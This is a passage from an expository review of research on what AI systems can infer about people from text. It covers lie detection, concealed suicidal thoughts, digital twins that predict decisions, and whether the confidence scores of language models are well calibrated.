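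The experiment may understate what a better classifier could do. To keep out terms specific to one website, Soldner and colleagues removed any feature that didn't vary within every group, which discarded 94% of the single words and nearly all the word pairs. Some of those might have been real signs of lying. The Amazon reviews may also include fakes, since sellers have found ways around purchase verification. But the jump in accuracy is too large for either problem to explain.

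### Newer tests of language models

Fine-tuned language models show the same pattern. Miah and colleagues tested models on the hotel reviews, transcripts of people describing someone they liked or disliked, and transcripts from real trials. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from text alone.

| Model | Hotel reviews | Descriptions of people | Trial testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
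| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 90.3 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 74.5 | 55.7 | 79.6 |

The 92.3% result for hotel reviews is less impressive than it looks because the truthful and fake reviews came from different places, and differences between those sources could have helped the model tell them apart. In the descriptions of people, every speaker took part in the same study and told both truths and lies, so source differences could not help, and no model reached 70%.

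There are other reasons to treat GPT-4o's 79.6% on trial testimony with caution. The dataset has only 121 clips, and its labels are based on trial outcomes, with a guilty verdict taken to indicate lying. A guilty verdict doesn't prove that a particular statement was false. The trials were also public, so GPT-4o's training data may have included accounts of some of them.

Models' explanations for their answers show how they rely too heavily on sensible cues. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama's explanation cited specific details or the lack of them. Llama called 67 of the reviews fake because they lacked detail, but 13 of those were genuine. It judged the other 19 genuine because they were detailed, but 7 of those were fake. Llama was wrong more often when it applied this cue to descriptions of people. It judged 16 of them deceptive because they were vague, but 11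 were true. In one true account, the speaker said that friends had stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason", without saying what the reason was. People often talk like this when they are upset or assume that the listener understands.

In a test from August 2026, Markowitz and Levine gave 700 statements from five datasets to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each prompt described one of seven theories of deception, and half the prompts also contained passages from the theory's main publications. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were 54.6% accurate, about the same as unaided people. Including the passages made no difference to accuracy.

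The choice of theory evidently changed how readily the models called statements true without helping them tell lies from truths. Accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8% depending on the theory, while the share of statements called true ranged from 32.2% with the verifiability approach to 88.1% with truth-default theory. Overall, the models called 58.3% of statements true. If there were equal numbers of truths and lies, they recognised about 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies.

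Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models on average, and also the most likely to judge a text truthful. The result is weak evidence about the best current systems, because stronger models are now available and two of the four date from 2024. The models received no labelled examples and every prompt described a theory, so the study also doesn't show how they would perform with examples or without a theory.

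### Whether 75% is a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues argue that the accuracy of lie detection from words has a ceiling of 70 to 75%. Their best evidence is that unrelated methods have similar accuracy. Trained people who score statements for reality-monitoring details or similar criteria reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying more demanding reach 71%. If the ceiling existed only because computer models were too crude, 25 years of improvement should have made them clearly more accurate than these manual methods.

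But 74.4% is an average across both good and badly designed models, so it can't show how well the best possible system would do.

Faulty labels could also lower the measured accuracy. If a system is right with probability a, and a share e of the labels are wrong independently of the system's mistakes, it will agree with the labels at a rate of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. A system that was right 80% of the time would score 74% if one label in ten was wrong. Verifying the statements would then raise the score without any change to the system.

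Better labels could lower accuracy scores as easily as raise them. In the meta-analysis, accuracy was lower in studies with verifiable ground truth than in studies that instructed people to lie, and it was only 60 to 70% on the controlled reviews by Soldner and colleagues. Some published figures near 75% may therefore be too high.

Fine-tuning a current large model is more promising, but the results so far come from small models and narrow datasets. The meta-analysis recommends training one general model on the available datasets combined, across languages and types of lie. Such a model might well exceed 75% on lies similar to those in its training data. It seems less likely to do so on all lies, because some leave no trace in the text, as when a practised liar describes a real day's work and changes only the date.

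Liars can also adapt. Pfründer and colleagues found that rewording a statement can defeat a lie classifier. A classifier tested on people who don't expect a machine to judge their words may therefore be less accurate on people who do.

### Omission, partial truth and denial

Concealment is harder to detect than fabrication because it leaves less text to analyse. Information manipulation theory, one of the seven theories that Markowitz and Levine used, predicts that omission is the most common means of deception. Yet 63.67% of the reports in the meta-analysis focused on fabrication, so its 74.4% figure is little evidence of how well a system can recognise what someone has left out.

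A message can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. If an employee reports on a project by writing, "I spoke to the client on Monday and have all the figures", both claims may be true, but the message doesn't state how much of the work is done. Without another record, such as the file's editing history, a system can detect this gap only by comparing the message with what a complete answer would include. Language models may be better at this than word counts are, because they can predict what a progress report normally covers. But people leave things out for many reasons, including haste and the belief that the reader already knows.

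An embedded lie is a false detail within a mostly true account. The true part supplies real places, times and sensations, which many classifiers treat as signs of honesty. For example, a claimant who really was in a car accident can describe it vividly and exaggerate only the damage.

Longer denials give a system more text to analyze than one-word denials, but the results are erratic. Two of Markowitz and Levine's datasets contained interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game, some truthfully. On these interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory in the prompt. A system whose accuracy depends so much on the prompt is a poor basis for rejecting anyone's denial.

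### How often people deny suicidal thoughts

Denial of distress has been studied most closely in suicide research. Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 papers. About half of the people who had suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in the week or month beforehand, as had about 30% of those who attempted suicide.

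A denial of suicidal thoughts is weak reassurance. If nearly everyone without such thoughts also denies them, a denial is about half as likely from someone who has them as from someone who doesn't, so it cuts the odds that the person has them by about half. This is true whether the listener is a clinician or a chatbot.

A larger review, *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), gives an even higher figure. It combined 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was nearly 80%. But many of the assessments took place years before the death, and suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, so some of these people were probably telling the truth when asked. Obegi's figures for the final week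 or month are better evidence of concealment, although thoughts can also arise within a month.

Some people deny suicidal thoughts because of how the question is worded. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. When shown a list of more specific thoughts, 14% of them said they had thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. Another 38% reported passive thoughts, such as wishing they were dead. Some may have said no because they did not consider their thoughts serious. If so, a system would be wrong to classify their answers as lies, but it would miss their distress if it relied on those answers alone.

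The way people are asked also affects whether they disclose suicidal thoughts. A study described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) found that nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi told the magazine that patients fear shame, stigma and being sent to hospital. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) reports that, of 66 psychotherapy clients asked why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, 70% mentioned fear.

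These people had told an app or a researcher things they would not tell an interviewer or therapist. Changing who asks, or what happens after an honest answer, may therefore reveal more than analyzing a denial more closely. People would probably become less open if they expected software to report them.

### How people use machine lie judgements

In practice, a person usually decides what to do with a machine's verdict, but experiments so far give little evidence that people catch the machine's errors. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

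In a 2025 experiment, Loconte and colleagues analysed the answers of 373 people, who each judged ten accounts of events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline. Half the accounts contained lies. Beside each account, participants saw a verdict attributed to an AI, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and then gave their own rating on the same scale. The researchers had invented the AI and generated its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others.

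Participants rated accounts an average of 19 points more truthful than the AI did when it called them lies, and about 5 points less truthful when it called them true. The group with the accurate AI followed it more closely, but both groups differed most from the AI when it was most confident that an account was a lie.

Participants seem to have been especially reluctant to accept confident accusations. Their disagreement with the AI grew with its confidence only when it alleged a lie. When it judged an account true, the average distance stayed about the same at every level of confidence. The scale could explain part of the growth, since somebody who always answered near the middle would also differ most from the most extreme verdicts, but it can't explain why the growth appeared only for alleged lies. The researchers suggest that people start by assuming honesty and see a social penalty for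 calling someone a liar. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also moved further from its verdicts.

When the AI was good, this reluctance made participants do worse than the AI did. Its verdicts had an AUC of 0.90, while the participants who saw them reached 0.76. With the poor AI, the participants' AUC was 0.57 and the AI's was 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. But people outside a laboratory have better reasons for caution. No real system has shown 89% accuracy on lies of every kind, and where few people lie, most accusations from a system with 75% accuracy would be false.

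In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, also described by Loconte and colleagues, some participants always saw a lie detector's predictions and others could choose whether to see them. Those who chose to see them were more likely to accept an accusation than those who had no choice. A manager who chooses to run an employee's message through a lie detector may likewise be less cautious about accepting an accusation, and may already half suspect the employee.

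## Predicting a person's next decision from past behaviour

A person's phrasing matters less for predicting their decisions than for recognising their feelings or lies. The most useful evidence is usually a record of what they did or said before. Similarly, in the emotion competition described earlier, the best forecasts of someone's next mood rating used their recent ratings and ignored the text.

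*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data on 2,058 Americans, who each answered 500 questions about their personality, finances, opinions and shopping. In one question, respondents see a box of 30 Capri Sun juice pouches priced at $9.43 and say whether they would buy it.

### Three ways to predict one purchase

The simplest method is to extrapolate from the person's own record. If a shopper has bought juice in seven of the past ten weeks, the estimated chance of a purchase this week is 70%. If the shopper has answered the same question before, the prediction is that they will give the same answer again. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) compared 30 respondents' answers about 20 products with the same people's answers two weeks later, and 85% were identical. But extrapolation needs a record of the same choice or a very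 similar one, so it is little help in predicting whether a shopper will buy a product they have never seen, or whether an employee will resign from a first job.

A system can also predict a person's decision from the answers of similar people. Suppose 200 other respondents resemble the shopper in income, household size and attitude to spending, and 130 of them say they would buy the juice. The system then predicts a 65% chance that the shopper would buy it. (The counts are invented.) Online shops in the late 1990s used much the same method, and statistical models refine it by learning which characteristics are associated with buying. The method requires other people's answers to the same question, and it misses the ways this shopper differs from them.

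A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's record and answers as that person would. It doesn't need anyone's earlier answer to the question, because it can use general knowledge, for example that Capri Sun is a familiar drink that parents buy for children. Deng and colleagues gave gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, each respondent's other survey answers. The model correctly predicted 57% of the purchase answers from the first round and 56% of those from the repeat, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

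Much of the record seems to have hindered prediction. When the researchers replaced it with the answers to seven relevant questions, accuracy rose to 62% and 63%. The questions covered restraint in spending and dislike of commonplace brands, and the model also had a written rule for when each theme applied. For example, a dislike of commonplace brands would count against buying one as familiar as Capri Sun. Larger models that read the whole record, including gpt-5.4, did not reliably outperform the small model. The test had only 30 respondents, and the rule applies only to purchases like these.

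Systems can combine the methods, and the person's own record is often the most valuable input. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) predicted how 301 young smokers would rate messages about quitting on five-point scales. The best digital twins, language models given seven of each person's earlier ratings, predicted 45% to 49% of the remaining ratings exactly. Statistical models based on characteristics such as age and nicotine dependence predicted 30% to 38%. Language models given people's characteristics but not their earlier ratings predicted at most 39%, so most of the gain must have come from the ratings.

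### Two yardsticks for accuracy

Predictions can be compared with always guessing the most common answer, which scored 90% in the earlier example of stressed writers. If two thirds of shoppers would refuse the juice, always guessing "refuse" would score 67%. Deng and colleagues' twins scored less than that overall, even with the seven relevant answers.

The other yardstick is test-retest consistency, or how often people give the same answer when asked again. People change their minds, misread questions, or never had a firm view, so even they can't reproduce all their own answers. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the retest figure and report the result as normalised accuracy.

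Toubia and colleagues' twins had an accuracy of 71.7%, which they give as 87.7% of the retest level. Dividing 71.7 by 0.877 gives about 82, so people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. This is not the share of identical answers, though, because the researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale

A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. This scoring is so generous that random guesses reached 59.2%, which is 72% of the retest level of 81.7%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between random guessing and human consistency the twins closed. They scored 71.7%, which closes (71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2), or about 56%, of that gap.

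Retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit on prediction accuracy either. If a shopper says yes to the juice nine times out of ten, more or less at random, two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but a program that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A twin could therefore score above 100% of the retest level and still make mistakes.

### Simulations of 1,052 interviewed people

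*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known digital twins. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also took surveys and played economic games, then repeated the measures two weeks later. The researchers put each person's information into a prompt and asked a language model to answer as that person. The current version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

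The table shows the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. In most cases, a prediction counts as correct only if it is identical to the person's answer. The last column places each method on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100% is how consistently people repeat their own answers.

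| Method | Accuracy | Share of retest level | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Statistical model trained on other people's answers | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller language model, fine-tuned on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
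| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A twin that knew only facts such as a person's age, race and politics reached 76% of human consistency, which was barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Adding interviews and surveys improved its predictions noticeably. The statistical model did as well as the best prompted twin, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. The twin's practical advantage is that it can answer a question nobody has been asked yet.

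Very little of the accuracy came from people's phrasing. When Park and colleagues reduced each interview to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the speaker's wording, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more, even though the researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

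### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 respondents back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing news articles, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' predictions. The table uses the scoring that gives credit for near misses. The correlations show how well the predictions distinguished between respondents on the same question.

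| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 survey answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The survey answers made the predictions only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than those of a model given no information about the person. The correlation improved more, which is possible because a model can rank people better without getting closer to their actual answers. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 are no closer than predictions of 3 for both, but they rank the two people correctly.

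Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, an older model, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve them overall. The twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to the ones the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented.

Such a twin can have a low average error because it predicts a typical person. Suppose 80% of people score 3 on a personality trait, 10% score 1.5 and 10% score 4.5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone has an average error of 0.3, but it is wrong by 1.5 for the other 20%. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026). They gave four models people's Facebook posts and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the writer would. The models were more accurate for people near the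 middle of a trait than for those at the extremes, and reading the posts did not consistently make them more accurate.

Those models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are also old. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 had the same problem when it received only demographics. Its average error on personality traits was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the average for everybody. With interviews and surveys, the error fell to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when people retook the test themselves. Current models can therefore predict how a person differs from the average if they have enough relevant evidence.

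How closely the test questions matched the data about each person may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Park and colleagues' interviews covered many of the same areas of life as their test questions, while Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins from a long-running German household survey and tested them on other questions from that survey. Their best correlation was 0.59, about three times Peng and colleagues' figure. Adding more of each person's answers kept improving the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The studies also differed in model and country, so the match between data and questions is probably not the whole explanation.

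### Why groups are easier to predict than their members

Suppose 60% of all shoppers would buy a particular juice, and a model uses only this figure to predict what 1,000 of them will do. It predicts 600 purchases. If the shoppers decide independently, the actual number will be between about 570 and 630 in 95% of such groups, or within about three percentage points of the predicted share. For any one shopper, the model's best prediction is "will buy", which will be wrong 40% of the time. A larger group would make the predicted share more precise but wouldn't improve the predictions for individuals.

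Wang, Hunt and colleagues found the same contrast in real data in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (September 2026). They examined 12 classic experiments from Twin-2K-500, including one on framing, in which people become more willing to take a risk when the outcomes are described as losses rather than gains. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins, so the twins reproduced it fairly well. But among people who had seen the same version of the question, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins were almost no help in identifying who was more inclined to take the risk.

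The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. This limits how many participants researchers could replace with twins. At best, adding twins' predictions to a study reduces the variance of its estimate by about the square of the correlation. The highest correlation, 0.26, would reduce it by 6.7%, about as much as recruiting 7% more people would. The median would reduce it by less than 0.1%. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini. In a separate test on attitudes to political parties, newer models such as GPT-5.4 improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

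*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicted differences between groups without using interviews or individual training records. It got the direction of 84.3% of the differences right. A statistical model based on demographics got 76.8% right, so many of the differences must have been fairly easy to guess.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If every twin is too trusting of doctors, the average twin will be too. Toubia and colleagues asked people and their twins whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. Across Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The average answer of eight to ten randomly chosen people would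 have about the same expected error.

### Centaur and choices in experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model that predicts a person's next choice from their earlier choices and from what it has learned from many other people's. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees what each one pays. Centaur takes the instructions, the person's choices so far and the result of each choice, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

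The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of the training. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, and the specialised psychological models built for individual experiments averaged 0.56. Since e^−0.44 is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also outperformed those models when the experiment had a new cover story or an extra option.

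Critics suspected that such models merely continue patterns in a person's choices, such as alternating between left and right. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* by training smaller models on the same data, then hiding what people had seen and the feedback they had received, but leaving their past choices in place. This removed 75.7% of the models' gains from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so past choices alone can't explain the models' accuracy.

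In a study by Oh and Gobet, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting the choices of new people in familiar experiments. Larger models barely improved on this, perhaps because much of the remaining error is randomness in the choices themselves. On unfamiliar experiments, larger models did much better.

Centaur is weaker when it has to act without a person's choices to follow. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice when a hidden rule for sorting cards has changed. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and it predicted people's choices less accurately than a specialised model. When it played by itself, it kept using the old rule more often than people do.

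A description of the person adds little to a record of their choices in this kind of task. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models participants' ages, nationalities, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were available. The effect on predictions of individual choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is negligible. The study also found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting what people choose, so the chatbots that most companies would use for a digital twin are not the ideal starting point.

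### Survey answers and real actions

Most digital twins predict how people answer surveys. Even the juice question measures only whether people say they would buy the juice, and many people do not follow through on their intentions.

Park and colleagues' economic games came closer to real behaviour, because participants decided how to divide actual money. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.29 for twins with interviews and surveys, so the two-hour interviews didn't help. Randomness in the participants' choices can't be the main reason for these errors, since participants' own error on the retest was only 0.21. The twins tended to make choices closer to those that would earn the most money. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but only because the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone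 the same answer.

Online shopping offers a more natural test because shops record every click. In the task defined in *OPeRA* (2025), a model receives a shopper's profile, the pages they have seen and their actions so far in the session, and has to predict their next action. *Customer-R1* (2025) counts a prediction as correct only if every part of it matches what the shopper did. For a search, for example, the model has to predict both the search box and the exact words typed.

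By a similar measure, *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) reports an accuracy of 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on shopping data, reached 17.3%. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The task is also harder than the low figures suggest, because a page may offer dozens of possible clicks. Predicting only the type of click would be far easier. In *OPeRA*, 20.8% of clicks were on reviews and only 6.4% were on purchase buttons, so a program that always predicted "review" would get the type right about a fifth of the time.

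The untrained models in the 2025 study also moved towards a purchase too soon, whereas real shoppers browsed and changed their searches. Researchers now measure such differences separately. *ShopMind* (November 2026), a simulator, uses real logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and scores session length and purchase rate as well as the exact next action. A simulator could do well on session length and purchase rate but still predict a shopper's next click poorly.

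### Decisions months or years away

Predictions generally get worse as the gap between the record and the decision grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shopper who buys the same juice every month has a 95% chance of continuing the habit from one month to the next. The chance of an unbroken habit is 0.95¹², or 54%, after a year and 29% after two years. A model that predicts next month's shopping very well may be no better than a coin toss at predicting the same month next year.

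A forecast has to be judged against how consistently people answer the same questions over the same length of time. The 85% consistency on purchase questions was measured over two weeks. People would probably agree less with their own answers from two years ago, so the two-week figure would be a misleading benchmark for a two-year forecast.

The best-known test of long-range prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. They gave 160 teams of researchers thousands of facts about American children and their families, collected from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. They were barely better than a simple four-variable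 model that included an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

Later work with more data has had better results predicting death. Life2vec, a model that Danish and American researchers published in 2023, processes records of millions of Danes' jobs, incomes, addresses and medical diagnoses as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words. It was more accurate than the other methods the researchers tried at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following four years. This is consistent with the Fragile Families result, because serious illness often appears in medical records before a death, while a teenager's grades may depend on a teacher or a friend whom nobody has recorded.

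Habits are easiest to predict when circumstances stay the same. A shopper whose children leave home may immediately stop buying juice, however regularly they bought it before. Resignations are harder to predict because most people seldom resign, and often do so in response to something new, such as a job offer or a change of manager. Resignations are also rare in any given month, so even a good model will raise many false alarms. A longer record of the employee's past behaviour will not help much. More recent information might, but it can't include a job offer that hasn't arrived yet.

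## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Many of the inferences described so far are only slightly better than guesses. They could still be useful if systems gave them suitably low probabilities, because a manager who reads "stressed, 55%" knows to check before acting. Whether the manager can trust that number depends partly on how the system produces it.

### Where the probability comes from

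A classifier computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. If a message scores 2 for "stressed" and 0 for "not stressed", the probability of stress is e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. The formula makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that 88% of such messages come from stressed writers.

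A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the probability of "stressed" can serve as the model's confidence. Longer answers are harder to handle because different strings can express the same answer, so "stressed", "tense" and "under strain" may divide the probability between them (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*). Many users also can't see these probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through online services, and none returned usable token probabilities.

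Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence, for example as "80%", or ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives the same answer.

These methods can disagree about a single message. Suppose a model labels "Fine. You'll have it tonight" as stressed with a token probability of 0.97, states 75% confidence, and gives the same label in six of ten runs. This can happen when a model reasons before it answers. Once it has written "so the writer is probably stressed", it is almost certain to give "stressed" as the label, so the token probability mostly reflects the reasoning already written. In the other four runs, the model reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

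The prompt also affects a model's measured confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text that came before them. The average token confidence was 0.149 when an answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers specify which kind of confidence they are testing.

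A model's activations may indicate whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence does not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. On the same questions, linear probes on their activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8.

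### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a system estimates the probability of stress for ten messages, and the writers then report whether they were stressed. (The numbers are invented.)

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of stress | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stressed (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
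| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group predictions with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with its share of true cases:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |share of true casesₘ − average probabilityₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Three of the four writers at 0.9 were stressed, a share of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. One of the two writers at 0.6 was stressed, and none of the four at 0.1 was, so the gap is 0.1 in both groups. The ECE is (4 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.1) / 10, or 0.12.

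The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability, p, and the outcome, y:

Brier score = Σ (p − y)² / N

The squared errors add up to 1.40, which gives a score of 0.14. Message 4 accounts for more than half of the total because the system gave stress a 90% probability and was wrong. A perfect score is zero on both measures.

A program that gave every message a 0.4 probability of stress would have an ECE of zero, since 40% of these writers were stressed. But it would be useless for deciding whom to ask about their workload, because it treats everyone alike. Its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. Its Brier score would also be worse than the first system's, at (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24 compared with 0.14.

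The ECE also depends on which probability researchers score. Studies of language models usually score confidence in the chosen answer, so a 0.1 probability of stress becomes 90% confidence in "not stressed". Scored this way, the first system was right in seven of its eight 90% cases. Its ECE is only 0.04 because its overconfidence about stress partly cancels its underconfidence about the absence of stress. The Brier score stays at 0.14. Ten messages are far too few for a real test, since even a perfectly calibrated system would get at least one of four 90% predictions wrong about a third of the time.

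### Hard questions and easy ones

In a May 2026 study, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. These averages combine overconfidence on some sets with underconfidence on others. GPT-4o was right on 36% of the logic puzzles with an average confidence of 86%, and on 93% of the reading questions with an average confidence of 79%.

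Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed one in which only the difficulty changes. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses how old the person will be at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true probability. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but not by enough. Their average confidence went from 34.2% for the one-year margin to 80.5% for the 20-year margin, while the true probability went from 9.6% to 92.0%.

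The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on this test, compared with 0.15 for the others. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the answers without such signs, the models were still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If this pattern also holds for inferences about people, models will be most overconfident about messages that contain the least evidence, like the employee's curt reply.

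*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, May 2026) tested eight models on scoring texts for 14 qualities, such as politeness, hate speech and how positive the emotion was. A score counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, for example 10 points on a 100-point scale. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. GPT-5-mini's scores had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.61, but its ECE was 0.47. For the four open models, an average of the token probabilities was better calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.18 to 0.23.

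Wang and colleagues also showed that trusting such confidence can distort a result. They estimated how changes in consumer prices were related to the tone of the US central bank's minutes. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's labels. When they tried to remove errors by keeping only the sentences that the model had scored with more than 90% confidence, the coefficient fell to 0.026, even further from the estimate from human labels.

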